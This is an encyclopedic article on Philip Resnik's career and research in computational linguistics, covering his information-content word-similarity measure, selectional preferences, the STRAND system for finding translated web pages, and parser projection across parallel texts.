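# Philip Resnik: career and research in computational linguistics

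## Career, companies and honors

Philip Resnik is a computational linguist and a professor of linguistics at the University of Maryland, where he has taught since 1996. His best-known work is a measure of how similar two words are in meaning, based on a hand-built hierarchy of word senses. He also devised ways to find translated pages on the Web and use them as data for machine translation, and later studied what people's language shows about their politics and mental health. In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2025), he argued that harmful bias follows from the design of large language models, which learn to predict words from very large amounts of text.

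### From Harvard to Maryland

Resnik received a bachelor's degree in computer science from Harvard in 1987 and a doctorate in computer and information science from the University of Pennsylvania in 1993, according to the University of Maryland's neuroscience directory. Before becoming a professor, he worked in three industrial laboratories. A more recent University of Maryland biography, *Philip Resnik*, says he was an associate scientist at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a graduate summer intern at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center, and a research scientist at Sun Microsystems Laboratories. IBM later gave him a graduate fellowship. The biographies don't give dates for these jobs, so his papers and patents are the best guide to what he did in them.

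At BBN, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he worked on Janus, an interface that let military users ask questions in ordinary English and get answers from several computer programs at once. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it under a contract that ran from December 1984 to September 1989, according to Weischedel's *Research and Development in Natural Language Understanding*. *Multiple Underlying Systems* (Bobrow, Resnik and Weischedel, 1990) describes the part of Janus that turned a question into a program. If a naval officer asked which submarine on a display was most likely to find a target within ten hours, one program had to identify the submarines the officer meant, another had to calculate how long each would take to get there, and a third had to calculate the probabilities. Janus translated the question into a logical formula, split the formula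 into clauses, and searched for an efficient set of program services that covered them all.

People had to write the knowledge behind this by hand. Janus had two competing services for finding the distance between two ships. One measured a great circle, at a cost of 1, and the other followed shipping lanes around land, at a cost of 5, and was far more accurate near a coast. If Janus had no method for computing a square root, the right response to a request for one was that it had no method. Bobrow and colleagues thought this a reasonable limit, and for a naval command center it probably was, but such a system covers only the language its builders have had time to describe.

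In the early 1990s much of the field turned to another source of knowledge, the corpus, a large collection of text used as data. A program can count how often two words in a corpus co-occur, either near each other or in a grammatical relation such as verb and object. These counts are useful because of the distributional hypothesis, an older idea in linguistics that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "patient" and "hospital", so a program can group them without being given a definition of either word.

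IBM was a center of this work. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) traces the main method behind today's large language models to Frederick Jelinek's speech recognition group, which worked at IBM in the 1970s and 1980s. The group's basic tool was the language model, a program that estimates how probable a string of words is. Resnik shares a patent from the laboratory with Peter Brown, Robert Mercer, Stephen and Vincent Della Pietra, and Stanley Chen. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, in *Speech recognition apparatus which predicts word classes from context*, begin with a standard rule of probability. If Y is the sound that reaches a microphone and W is a candidate string of words, then

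$$\Pr(W \mid Y) = \frac{\Pr(W)\,\Pr(Y \mid W)}{\Pr(Y)}$$

The language model supplies Pr(W), and a separate model of how words sound supplies Pr(Y | W). Pr(Y) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one is chosen. The formula works equally well for translation, with a foreign sentence as Y, and for spelling correction, with a typist's keystrokes as Y.

The hard part is estimating Pr(W), since most possible strings of words never occur in any corpus. The inventors proposed to predict each word in two steps, first its class c and then the word w itself, given the history h of the words before it:

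$$\Pr(w \mid h) = \Pr(c \mid h)\,\Pr(w \mid c, h)$$

In a simpler version, the last factor becomes Pr(w | c), the word's share of its class. For example, the days of the week might form a class. A corpus may contain "closed on Monday" many times and "closed on Thursday" never, but the model still gives Thursday a reasonable probability because it has figures for how often a day follows "closed on" and how common Thursday is among the days. Classes also greatly reduce the number of figures the model needs. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs of neighboring words. With 100 classes, the model needs 10,000 figures for pairs of classes and 10,000 for the words within their classes, or about 20,000 in total.

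The inventors filed for the patent in February 1992, according to the European Patent Office's 1993 record, and the US patent followed in November 1993. Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues formed word classes automatically from co-occurrence counts in a separate paper without Resnik, *Class-based n-gram models of natural language*. Some classes looked grammatical and others looked like groups of words with related meanings, depending on which counts they used.

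Word classes derived from counts in text have no labels, however, and the counts are grouped by spelling rather than sense, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money are counted together. WordNet, a database built by hand at Princeton, arranges English word senses in a hierarchy of labeled categories, in which a dog is a canine and a canine is a carnivore, but it does not record which nouns people use with which verbs. Resnik's 1993 dissertation at Penn, *Selection and Information*, combined WordNet's categories with counts from text. His measure of word similarity came out of the same work.

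Other researchers were trying similar combinations. In a 1995 paper, Resnik compared his method with David Yarowsky's, which learned which contexts go with each category in Roget's thesaurus, and with work by Marti Hearst and Hinrich Schütze, who had begun building statistical profiles of classes derived from WordNet.

His second patent comes from Sun and was filed in 1996. *Multilingual agent for use in computer systems*, by Resnik, Adams and colleagues, describes a program that sits between a reader and the Web and "gists" pages in unfamiliar languages. The program splits a page at headings, lists, tables and paragraphs, where the language might change, but ignores bold type and links. It compares the letter sequences in each piece with tables of their frequency in various languages and picks the most likely language. It then replaces words and phrases with equivalents in the reader's own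 language. A reader who partly knows the page's language can have only the uncommon words replaced.

The Sun patent was not issued until September 2003. University biographies credit Resnik with a third patent in progress, but Patent Leaderboard's *Philip Stuart Resnik*, with data through September 2025, still lists only two.

### The middle position

Resnik joined Maryland's faculty in 1996, with posts in the Linguistics department and the Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS). That year MIT Press published *The Balancing Act: Combining Symbolic and Statistical Approaches to Language*, which he edited with Judith Klavans. The book argued for combining symbolic approaches, which use rules and categories that people write down, as at BBN, with statistical methods like IBM's. Resnik had worked with both approaches by then.

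He has held this position for thirty years, with one change of emphasis. In a research statement written in or soon after 2012 and preserved on the Brain and Behavior Institute's *Resnik, Philip* page, he wanted "the right balance" between statistics free of linguistic knowledge and "linguistically informed techniques". The July 2026 version, on his University of Maryland college page, *Philip Resnik*, includes the knowledge of domain experts alongside that of linguists. This fits his current work, in which the expert is as likely to be a doctor as a linguist.

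Resnik belongs to a team, led by the communication professor Xiaoli Nan, that is building a chatbot for parents who are hesitant about the HPV vaccine. The National Cancer Institute is funding the project with a $2.8 million grant. According to UMIACS's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* (2025), language models write a broad set of possible replies in advance, and experts vet them. During a conversation, the system analyzes what the parent has said and picks a reply only from the vetted set. Resnik called this a "middle ground" between rigid scripts and the "wild west" of open-ended text. The team plans two randomized trials, one online comparing the chatbot with a standard government pamphlet and one in Baltimore clinics.

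### Students and companies

Several of his former students and postdocs now hold senior posts in the field. Mona Diab wrote her 2003 dissertation with him on how translations can help a program decide which sense of a word a writer meant. She now directs the Language Technologies Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Chris Dyer, who wrote his 2010 dissertation on ways to carry ambiguity through a translation system, taught at Carnegie Mellon and then moved to Google DeepMind in London, according to Resnik in *Philip Resnik's Advisees*. David Chiang came as a postdoc, built the translation system Hiero, and is now at Notre Dame. Noah Smith worked with Resnik as an undergraduate and wrote an honors thesis on detecting whether two texts are translations of each other. He graduated in 2001 and is now a professor at the University of Washington and its vice provost for artificial intelligence,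 according to UMIACS's *People* list of November 2026.

Some of these people joined companies that Resnik had ties to. The largest of his own ventures was CodeRyte, which applied language processing to doctors' notes and other clinical records. He had worked on clinical documentation since about 1999, and as technical co-founder he developed major parts of CodeRyte's core technology. 3M Health Information Systems bought the company in April 2012. Mike Nossal, a research programmer from Resnik's group, became a senior developer there.

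He was also lead scientist at Converseon, a social media consultancy, where he led the development of a system for sentiment analysis, the automatic detection of attitudes in text. Converseon later sold the system as ConveyAPI. His former student Stephan Greene, who wrote a 2007 dissertation on how a speaker's choice of sentence structure reveals their attitude, now works at Converseon. Resnik founded React Labs, which grew out of a smartphone app that collected people's reactions during live events such as political debates. 3M's *Philip Resnik, PhD* also lists Thematically among the companies he co-founded.

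Resnik currently advises NORC, FiscalNote and Trustible, according to the biography that Maryland's computer science department had online in November 2026. NORC is a nonpartisan social research organization at the University of Chicago. FiscalNote sells data analysis to people who deal with governments, and Trustible sells software for the responsible governance of AI. Resnik's connection to FiscalNote is again partly through a student, Vlad Eidelman, who finished his doctorate with Resnik in 2013, joined the company as principal scientist and rose to chief technology officer. FiscalNote went public in 2022.

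### Honors and present post

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main international society in the field, made Resnik a Fellow in 2020, one of nine that year. The ACL (2020) citation lists "symbolic-statistical methods for natural language processing" first, before his work across languages and across disciplines. Noah Smith also became a Fellow that year, which Resnik told Herd (2020), in *Resnik Recognized as 2020 ACL Fellow*, made the honor "extra sweet".

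Two years later, Resnik received an MPower professorship. The award comes from a partnership between the university's College Park campus, where he teaches, and the University of Maryland, Baltimore, and supports professors whose research needs both. UMIACS's *Resnik Selected for Prestigious MPower Professorship* (2022) announced it on November 7. He was one of six recipients, who each received $150,000 over three years. In one joint project at the time, he and the epidemiologist Katherine Goodman searched the notes in hospital records for signs that a patient had arrived from a nursing home or similar place, because such patients are more likely to carry antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

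In November 2026, UMIACS's *Philip Resnik* profile listed him as a professor of linguistics with an appointment in the institute and an affiliate appointment in computer science, while the computer science department's biography listed him as "MPower Professor". Professor is his academic rank, and MPower Professor is an additional title. The three-year award that began in November 2022 ended in late 2025, so either the partnership renewed it or the title remained in use after the funding ended.

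His role in the Computational Linguistics and Information Processing (CLIP) Laboratory, a UMIACS group, has changed over time. UMIACS's undated profile, *Philip Resnik*, lists him as associate director, and he called himself director in the later statement from about 2012. In December 2020 Herd described him as a member of the laboratory and "periodically" its director, which probably explains both earlier titles. The laboratory's November 2026 list includes him among the faculty without a director's title.

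## Selectional preference and word similarity

"The number two is blue" is grammatical but makes no sense, because numbers don't have colors. Resnik used it in his 1993 dissertation as an example of a selectional constraint, a limit on what a verb, adjective or other predicate can apply to. In the best-known account of these limits, Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor proposed in 1964 that the mental dictionary describes nouns with a small set of basic features and gives each verb a rule for each of its arguments. The subject of "hit" must be a human or a higher animal, and its object must be a physical object, so "Sincerity hit the baseball" breaks the rule for the subject. The same rule selects the right sense of "bachelor" in "The bachelor hit the baseball", since the word can also mean a young fur seal without a mate.

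A noun either passes such a rule or fails it, but people's reactions are more graded. In *Selectional constraints*, the journal article that grew out of his dissertation, Resnik (1996) repeats a conversation with a five-year-old. When asked if a cow could be green, the child replied that cows were "usually brown or white", but the answer for an idea was "No, silly!" It was also hard to say what the basic features were. No short list of features covers verbs with very narrow demands, such as the linguist James McCawley's examples "devein", which applies to shrimp and prawns, and "diagonalize", which applies to matrices.

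At the other extreme, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird had treated selectional constraints as ordinary inferences from what people know about the world. This account fits the facts better, but a program based on it would need a general theory of human knowledge and reasoning before it could reject a phrase like "green idea."

### Preferences in place of rules

Resnik assumed much less. He needed a hierarchy of noun classes, for which he used WordNet, and counts of which nouns occur with which verbs. He then measured how far a verb changes the usual mix of classes. If P(c) is the probability of class c among direct objects in general, and P(c | v) is its probability among the objects of verb v, the verb's selectional preference strength is

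$$S(v) = \sum_{c} P(c \mid v)\,\log_2 \frac{P(c \mid v)}{P(c)}$$

This quantity is the relative entropy between the two distributions, a standard measure in information theory. It shows, in bits, how much information the verb carries about its object.

For an invented example, suppose there are only two classes, food and everything else. Food makes up 10% of objects in general but 90% of the objects of "eat". Then

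$$S(\text{eat}) = 0.9\,\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.1} + 0.1\,\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 2.853 - 0.317 \approx 2.54 \text{ bits}$$

A verb whose objects are also 10% food leaves the proportions unchanged. Both logarithms are then zero, and so is its strength.

The strength describes the verb as a whole. To say how well a particular class fits, Resnik took that class's share of the sum and called it the selectional association:

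$$A(v,c) = \frac{P(c \mid v)\,\log_2 \dfrac{P(c \mid v)}{P(c)}}{S(v)}$$

In the invented example, food has an association of about 1.125 with "eat" and everything else has about −0.125. The associations add up to 1, and a negative value means that a class occurs less often with the verb than it does overall. A noun that belongs to several classes gets the highest of their scores.

A corpus contains words rather than classes, and most common nouns have several senses. Resnik dealt with this by dividing the credit for each occurrence equally among all the classes a noun might belong to. *Selectional Preference and Sense Disambiguation* (1997) gives the example of "drink coffee" and "drink wine". Coffee belonged to 13 WordNet classes and wine to 16, so "drink coffee" adds 1/13 to each of coffee's classes and "drink wine" adds 1/16 to each of wine's. Only the classes that contain both drinks,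 such as beverage, receive credit from both phrases. Over many examples, credit accumulates in the relevant classes, while the credit for irrelevant senses scatters.

### Tests against people and text

Using the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, Resnik measured a selectional preference strength of 4.38 for "drink" and 3.51 for "eat", against 0.82 for "get" and 0.72 for "make". "Push" scored fairly high, at 2.87, although one can push almost any physical object. In the corpus, 27% of the things people pushed were buttons. The scores evidently reflect what people usually write about, which differs somewhat from what a verb allows.

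Resnik then compared the model's scores with judgments that other researchers had collected for different purposes. Holmes and colleagues had given each of 16 verbs a plausible object and an implausible one, such as "warned the driver" and "warned the engine", and asked people to rate the sentences from 1 to 5. The plausible sentences averaged 4.5 and the implausible ones 2.2. The model's scores (associations multiplied by 100) averaged 2.69 and 1.45. The model ranked the plausible object higher for 11 of the 16 verbs, two of them by a margin of 0.01, while people did so for 15. Still, ten of the 16 plausible objects never occurred with their verb in the corpus, so a program that only counted pairs of words would have had no data on those combinations.

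Some of the mistakes came from ambiguity. "Tragedy" scored well as an object of "answer" because WordNet classed a dramatic tragedy as a kind of communication. When Resnik picked the right senses by hand, the model got 13 of the 16 verbs right. The score for "engine" as an object of "warn" shows a problem with the measure itself. The verb usually takes people as objects, and people and engines are both physical entities, so "engine" scored 3.61 against 4.73 for "driver". Nothing in the model indicates that being a person is what matters.

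A second comparison used 27 verb-object pairs that people had rated for typicality on a seven-point scale. The ratings correlated modestly with the model's scores (0.46). Without the three most extreme pairs, the correlation fell to 0.37 and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

The model did better on the question of which verbs can drop their objects. English speakers can say "John ate" but not "John brought", and linguists had long suspected that people leave out an object when the listener can easily guess it. If so, verbs that allow this should carry more information about their objects. Resnik sorted 34 common verbs by hand. The 15 that can drop their objects averaged 2.97 in strength, and the other 19 averaged 1.73. He found the same difference in counts from parents talking to children and in objects that people had supplied in an experiment.

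He also checked up to 100 occurrences of each verb in the Brown Corpus. "Drink" had no object 45% of the time, and "eat" 32%. Across the verbs, selection strength and omission rate had a correlation of 0.48. "Pour" and "wear" select strongly but never omitted their objects in the sample, so Resnik concluded that strong selection is necessary for omission but not sufficient. "Call" fits this conclusion poorly, since it omitted its object 7% of the time even though its strength was only 1.52, lower than that of several verbs that never omitted theirs.

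In the 1997 paper, Resnik used the model to choose the right sense of a word. In "Mary drank burgundy", the verb should be enough to show that burgundy is a wine and not a color. He scored each sense of a noun by the best association among the classes above it in WordNet. He trained the model on about 800,000 words of the Brown Corpus and tested it on parts of the rest, where WordNet's builders had marked the correct senses. For ambiguous objects of verbs, the model chose correctly 44.3% of the time, compared with 28.5% for random choice. The gain was smaller for nouns after adjectives, at 35.3% compared with 29.1%.

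Even for verbs, the test favored the method, since Resnik used only the 100 verbs that select most strongly. Always choosing a word's most frequent sense had scored 58.2% in an earlier study of several parts of speech, but that method needs text in which people have already marked the senses, and Resnik doubted there would be enough of it any time soon. He concluded that many verbs and modifiers select too weakly to help much in choosing a sense, and that preferences could add to other evidence, such as the topic of the passage, but not replace it.

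### Similarity as shared information

Resnik built his measure of word similarity from the same hierarchy and counts from the same corpus. Similarity here is narrower than relatedness. Cars are more closely related to gasoline than to bicycles, but they are more similar to bicycles.

In *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (1995), Resnik objected to measuring similarity in WordNet by counting the links on the shortest path between two concepts, because links don't all cover the same distance. WordNet had a single link from rabbit ears to television antenna, a small step, and a single link from phytoplankton to living thing, a very large one. Some parts of the hierarchy, such as the biological categories, are also much more finely divided than others, so the number of links depends partly on how much detail the builders put in.

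He replaced the links with probabilities. Every time a noun occurs in the Brown Corpus, it adds one to the count of each class that contains it. An occurrence of "dime" counts for dime, for coin, for cash and so on up the hierarchy. Unlike in the model of verbs, each class gets full credit, because the question for each class is simply whether the noun belongs to it. Dividing a class's count by the total number of nouns gives p(c), the probability that a noun in the corpus belongs to class c. This can only rise or stay the same on the way up, and it reaches 1 at a single top class. The information content of a class is −log p(c), so a rare, specific class has a high value and the top class has zero. The similarity of two concepts is the information content of the most informative class that includes both:

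$$\text{sim}(c_1, c_2) = \max_{c \,\in\, S(c_1, c_2)} \left[-\log p(c)\right]$$

Here S(c₁, c₂) is the set of classes above both concepts. The lowest class above both nickel and dime is coin, while the lowest above both nickel and credit card is medium of exchange, which is higher up. If one noun in 1,000 were a coin and one in 250 a medium of exchange (invented figures), the first pair would score about 10 bits and the second about 8.

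For words with several senses, Resnik took the highest score over all combinations of senses. This often works well. "Doctor" can mean a physician or the holder of a Ph.D., and "nurse" can mean a health worker or a nanny. The two medical senses share the class health professional, which scores 8.84, while every other combination shares only person, which scores 2.01.

Resnik tested the measure on 30 pairs of nouns that 38 students had rated for similarity in a 1991 experiment by George Miller and Walter Charles. WordNet lacked one of the nouns, which left 28 pairs. The correlation with the students' average ratings was 0.79 for information content and 0.66 for link counting. Resnik also gave the pairs to ten graduate students and postdocs at Penn. Their individual ratings had an average correlation of 0.90 with the original ones, which he treated as the upper limit for a program.

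Scoring two words by their most similar senses can also give badly wrong results. "Tobacco" scored 7.63 with "alcohol", since both are drugs, but 8.26 with "horse", because "horse" is slang for heroin and WordNet classed tobacco and heroin as narcotics. Resnik thought such cases were probably rare. He suggested weighting the shared classes by their relevance to the context, so that the narcotic class would count little in most texts but much more in a news report about drug dealers.

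Resnik also reported that a rival measure by Claudia Leacock and Martin Chodorow did better than his on the 28 pairs. Their measure divides the path length by twice the depth of the hierarchy and takes the negative logarithm of the result. He therefore ran a second test on 100 noun pairs from online newsgroups, and there his own measure did better. The 1999 journal version, *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, gives the figures for the second test.

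| Measure | Correlation, 28 pairs | Correlation, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Leacock and Chodorow | slightly higher than 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Link counting, zero for unconnected words | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| Link counting, with an added top class | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The last row weakens the 1995 result considerably. WordNet then had several separate hierarchies, and in the original test Resnik set the link-counting similarity of words in different hierarchies to zero. Joining the hierarchies under an artificial top class made link counting perform almost as well as his measure on the original pairs. The second test, where most pairs had little in common, is therefore stronger evidence for information content. By path length, white oak and red oak are no closer than plant and animal, so the measure overrates many unrelated pairs. Resnik interpreted the results to mean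 that the value of a similarity measure can depend on the mix of items in the test.

The 1999 article also applied the measure to ambiguous phrases with "and". In "a bank and warehouse guard", one person guards both places, whereas "a policeman and park guard" refers to two people. One clue is whether the nouns agree in number, as in "business and university groups". In a set of 89 longer phrases, such as "mail fraud and bribery charges", number agreement gave an answer in only 40% of cases, and 81% of those answers were correct. Resnik then used similarity, weighted by selectional association, for the remaining phrases. This raised the share of cases with an answer to 85%, and 82% of those answers were correct. An earlier experiment on shorter phrases had found no clear benefit from similarity, because agreement and a simple default already did as well as any combination of methods.

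### Revisions and later uses

Resnik's formula uses only the shared class and ignores how far below it the two concepts are. Jiang and Conrath, in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy* (1997), complained that a bicycle therefore gets the same score with a fork as with tableware in general. They turned the measure into a distance. If IC is information content and c is the shared class, the simplest form is

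$$\text{dist}(c_1, c_2) = IC(c_1) + IC(c_2) - 2\,IC(c)$$

Lin, in *An Information-Theoretic Definition of Similarity* (1998), started from general assumptions about similarity, one of which was that anything is perfectly similar to itself. For a hierarchy, they lead to a ratio of the same quantities:

$$\text{sim}_{\text{Lin}}(c_1, c_2) = \frac{2\,IC(c)}{IC(c_1) + IC(c_2)}$$

Suppose nickel and dime each had an information content of 12 and coin had 10. Resnik's similarity would be 10, Jiang and Conrath's distance would be 4, and Lin's similarity would be about 0.83.

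Both revisions did slightly better than Resnik's measure on Miller and Charles's nouns. Jiang and Conrath reported a correlation of 0.828, against 0.794 for Resnik's measure, but that was for a fuller version of their formula, with settings chosen to give the best result on the same 30 pairs. The simple version above scored 0.811. Lin's measure scored 0.834 in his own tests, against 0.795 for Resnik's. With so few pairs, such small differences are only weak evidence that one measure is better than another.

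Resnik praised Lin's derivation but questioned its assumption that all identical pairs are equally similar. In experiments, people can judge identical twins to be more alike than two copies of a simple geometric shape. Resnik's own measure allows for this because a concept's similarity to itself increases with its information content.

The measure found a lasting use in biology. The Gene Ontology is a hierarchy of terms for what genes and their products do, and researchers attach these terms to entries in gene and protein databases. *Semantic similarity measures as tools for exploring the gene ontology* (2003) describes how Lord and colleagues adapted measures based on information content to this hierarchy. *Description and Evaluation of Semantic Similarity Measures Approaches* (2013) reports that they applied Resnik's measure to searches of DNA and protein sequence databases. Biological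 labels suit the measure better than English nouns do because each label stands for a single concept, which prevents the kind of confusion that arose over "horse".

Medicine has a similar resource in the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a hierarchy of symptoms and other abnormalities. Researchers use it to work out which disease or gene might explain a patient's condition. According to *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases*, Resnik's measure is part of, or the baseline for, virtually all such methods for rare diseases. The paper also uses a version of the measure to compare language models' output with existing databases. *INDIGENA* (2026) uses both Resnik's and Lin's formulas to predict which genes are involved in a disease.

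*Observed, Curated, Reused*, a November 2026 study of how researchers evaluate clinical AI, shows how such matching works. For each of a patient's symptoms, the program finds the symptom of a candidate disease that shares the most informative ancestor with it. It divides that ancestor's information content by that of the patient's symptom, then averages over all the patient's symptoms. Two different abnormalities can therefore partially match. The probabilities used to calculate information content come from the number of disease profiles that include a term, so rare findings count for more than common ones.

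Some recent work doesn't count occurrences. *KEEP* (2025), which builds numerical representations of medical codes, sets p(c) to the proportion of concepts in the hierarchy that lie below c. This is convenient, but it brings back some of the trouble Resnik had with links, because the score again depends on how finely people have divided each part of the hierarchy. *OC-Distill* (2026), a model for predicting risks in intensive care, uses a simpler score based on how much the paths to two diagnoses overlap. That score has a correlation of 0.84 with Resnik's measure.

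Resnik has returned to information theory in studies of how people predict words as they listen. In 2021, he and Shohini Bhattasali compared brain scans with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context. They calculated surprisal once from the nearby words and once from the broader topic, and the two versions matched activity in different brain regions. A 2022 study led by Christian Brodbeck and co-authored by Resnik used magnetic recordings of brain activity and found that listeners predict speech sounds from the current word alone and from the whole sentence at the same time.

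## Translated Web pages as data for machine translation

To translate with IBM's speech recognition formula, a program must estimate two probabilities. It can estimate how probable an English sentence is from an ordinary English corpus. To estimate how probable the foreign sentence is given the English one, it needs parallel text, which is text paired with its translation. If "maison" keeps appearing in the French versions of sentences that contain "house", the program can infer that one word translates the other.

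In the 1990s, statistical translation systems had little parallel text to learn from. According to *The Web as a Parallel Corpus* (Resnik and Smith, 2003), most work on statistical translation dealt with French and English because the proceedings of the Canadian parliament were the only large collection. For most other languages, researchers had only United Nations documents, religious texts or software manuals, which often came with fees or licensing restrictions.

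The Web was an obvious place to look for more translated text. Resnik's 1998 paper *Parallel Strands* described STRAND, a program that finds pairs of translated pages. Web authors tend to reuse the same layout when they publish the same content in two languages, so the program can compare the layouts of two pages without knowing either language.

### How STRAND finds a translation

STRAND first queried the search engine AltaVista for pages with one link labeled "English" and another labeled "French". The two links had to be within ten lines of each other in the page's HTML. Otherwise, a university page with a link to "English literature courses" and a link to a "French version" elsewhere on the page would have qualified. STRAND then treated the two linked pages as a candidate pair. Later it also looked for French pages with a link to an English version.

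*Embedding Web-based Statistical Translation Models in Cross-Language Information Retrieval*, which describes the rival system PTMiner, objected that only a small portion of sites with translations are organized around such index pages. A later version of STRAND could download whole sites and pair pages by their addresses. For a page whose address ended in "/english/home_en.html", it might look for one ending in "/big5/home_ch.html" (Big5 is a common encoding for Chinese characters).

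Next, STRAND reduces each page to a sequence of markup tags and text lengths. In Resnik's example, an English page has the title "Emergency Exit" and its French counterpart "Sortie de Secours". The English page repeats the title as a heading and the French page doesn't. STRAND lines up the two sequences with a standard method for comparing files, which leaves as few items unmatched as possible:

| English page | French page |
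|---|---|
| start of title | start of title |
| text, 13 characters | text, 15 characters |
| end of title | end of title |
| start of body | start of body |
| start of heading | (no match) |
| text, 13 characters | (no match) |
| end of heading | (no match) |
| text, 112 characters | text, 122 characters |

To pass, a pair must have fewer than 20% of its items unmatched, and the lengths of its matched pieces of text must be correlated at the 5% significance level, since longer passages usually have longer translations. STRAND ignores matched pieces of exactly equal length, which are nearly always computer code. One good pair in Resnik's first experiment had a correlation of 0.99. Another had a correlation of only 0.57 but passed easily because it had so many pieces of text. A bad pair had a correlation of 0.24, with more than 75% of its items unmatched.

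### The first tests

In a pilot test, Resnik judged 90 English-Spanish candidate pairs and found 24 real translations. STRAND accepted 17 pairs, of which 15 were correct. Its precision, the share of accepted pairs that were correct, was 88%, and its recall, the share of real translations that it accepted, was 62.5%.

The 1999 test was larger and had two independent judges. Resnik drew 326 English-French pairs at random from 16,763 candidates, and the judges agreed on 261 of them, rating 86 good and 175 bad. STRAND accepted none of the bad pairs and 68.6% of the good ones. Jinxi Xu of BBN later used a modified version of STRAND to collect 3,376 English-Chinese pairs, with 98% precision and 61% recall. All these recall figures leave out translations that the search never found, so they measure only the filter.

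Pages that are translations of each other can still be poorly translated, so Resnik and Smith asked two native Chinese speakers to rate 30 passages from the English-Chinese pages on a scale from 0 to 4, along with 30 human translations and 30 machine translations from another corpus. The Web passages had a median score of 3.25, between "mostly" and "entirely" the same meaning, compared with 2.5 for the machine translations. But the Web passages had passed a strict filter for sentence-like text, so the rest of the collection was probably worse.

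### Checking the words and searching the Archive

Resnik and Smith made three changes in their 2003 article. First, they used thresholds learned from the judges' verdicts, because the original ones had rejected almost a third of the good French pairs. To learn them, they trained decision trees, which classify a pair through a series of yes-or-no questions. The trees allowed more mismatches than Resnik's original thresholds had. They typically rejected a pair if its difference score was above 37%, and otherwise accepted it if it had more than 11 matched pieces of text.

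The second change was a test of whether the words translate each other, which also works on text without markup. The program links words in the two texts with a bilingual dictionary, using each word only once. Words without a partner count as links to nothing. The score is

$$\text{tsim} = \frac{\text{number of links between two words}}{\text{number of all links}}$$

"Maria doesn't like fruit" and "Maria n'aime pas de fruits" have four links between words and three words left over, so the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. The score is an application of Lin's definition of similarity. For French, the best threshold was 0.44. The dictionary didn't have to be very good. Smith and Resnik expanded theirs with word pairs from the Bible and pairs of similarly spelled words, some of which were plainly wrong, such as "answer" and "passer".

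The third change was to search the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores copies of Web pages and held about 120 terabytes at the time. Because comparing every English page with every Arabic page would have taken far too long, the program removed from each address anything that might indicate a language, such as "english", "arabic", "en" or "ar". It then grouped the addresses that had become identical. For example, "/English/English.htm" and "/Arabic/arabic.htm" on a Saudi bank's site both became "//.htm". This produced 8,294 English-Arabic candidates from almost 20 million addresses.

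| Method | French precision | French recall | Arabic precision | Arabic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every candidate | – | – | 89.9% | 100% |
| Structure, original thresholds | 100% | 68.6% | 88.9% | 6.8% |
| Structure, learned thresholds | 95.8% | 84.1% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Words only | 83.3% | 92.1% | 76.9% | 99.3% |
| Structure and words | 97.4% | 98.0% | 95.1% | 98.5% |

Combining the two kinds of evidence clearly worked for French. The original thresholds had worked well for French and Chinese but failed almost completely for Arabic. Matching addresses was already so accurate that filtering could add little, and the test had only 15 bad pairs, too few to measure the gain precisely.

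The Arabic figures are also an uncertain guide to the final corpus. The judges' sample came from the full set of candidates, nearly 5,000 of which were from one site, Maktoob. If the sample was typical, more than half of it came from that site. Many of the Maktoob candidates were marketplace pages with a notice that no items were available, and Resnik and Smith left the site out of the final corpus. The remaining 1,821 pairs of pages had about 1.0 million English words and 1.3 million Arabic ones, counting punctuation marks.

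The Archive also made the data easier to distribute. Copyright made it risky to republish other people's pages, so Resnik published lists of addresses instead. By April 2002, only 67% of the French pairs and 43% of the Chinese pairs could still be downloaded. Addresses in the Archive point to stored copies, which don't change when the original site does.

### Carrying grammar across a translation

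Resnik and his colleagues also used parallel text to build parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences. Training a parser usually required a treebank, a collection of sentences whose structure people had marked by hand, and few languages had a large one. In *Bootstrapping parsers via syntactic projection across parallel texts* (2005), Hwa, Resnik and colleagues instead parsed the English side of a parallel corpus, transferred the structure to the other side, and trained a parser on the result.

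The structure is a tree in which each word depends on another. Suppose a program has aligned "reads" with the Spanish "lee" and "books" with "libros". Since "books" is the object of "reads", "libros" becomes the object of "lee". If an English word has no counterpart, the method inserts an empty word in its place. The method leaves a foreign word without a counterpart out of the tree.

This assumes that the two languages build the sentence in the same way. Zeman and Rosa's 2020 lecture on the method, *Projection of Trees across Parallel Texts*, uses the sentence "He took a picture of my daughter" and its Czech translation, "Vyfotil si moji dceru". Czech expresses "took a picture" with a single verb, "vyfotil", and "moji dceru" ("my daughter") is its direct object. In English, "of my daughter" is attached to "picture", a noun that the Czech sentence doesn't have.

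To measure how much error this assumption causes, Hwa and colleagues projected trees for 100 Spanish and 88 Chinese sentences, using correct English trees and correct word alignments. The projected trees scored 37% for Spanish and 38% for Chinese on the F-score, which combines precision and recall, so most of the error came from the assumption. A few dozen rules, written by hand in less than a month, raised the scores to 70% and 67%. One rule attached a Spanish reflexive pronoun to the verb on its left. Another did the same for Chinese aspect markers, small words that show, for example, whether an action is complete. *Evaluating Translational Correspondence using Annotation Projection* (2003) had already reported the Chinese improvement, as a relative gain of 76%.

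The full experiment had to rely on automatic parses and alignments, which contain many errors. Hwa and colleagues therefore discarded most of the projected trees, including any in which more than 20% of the English words had no Spanish counterpart. Zeman and Rosa give the F-scores of the resulting parsers on new sentences:

| Parser | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Words simply linked from left to right | 33.8% | 35.1% |
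| The same, corrected by the rules | – | 44.3% |
| Trained on all projected trees | 67.3% | – |
| Trained on filtered projected trees | 72.1% | 53.9% |
| Commercial parser | 69.2% | – |
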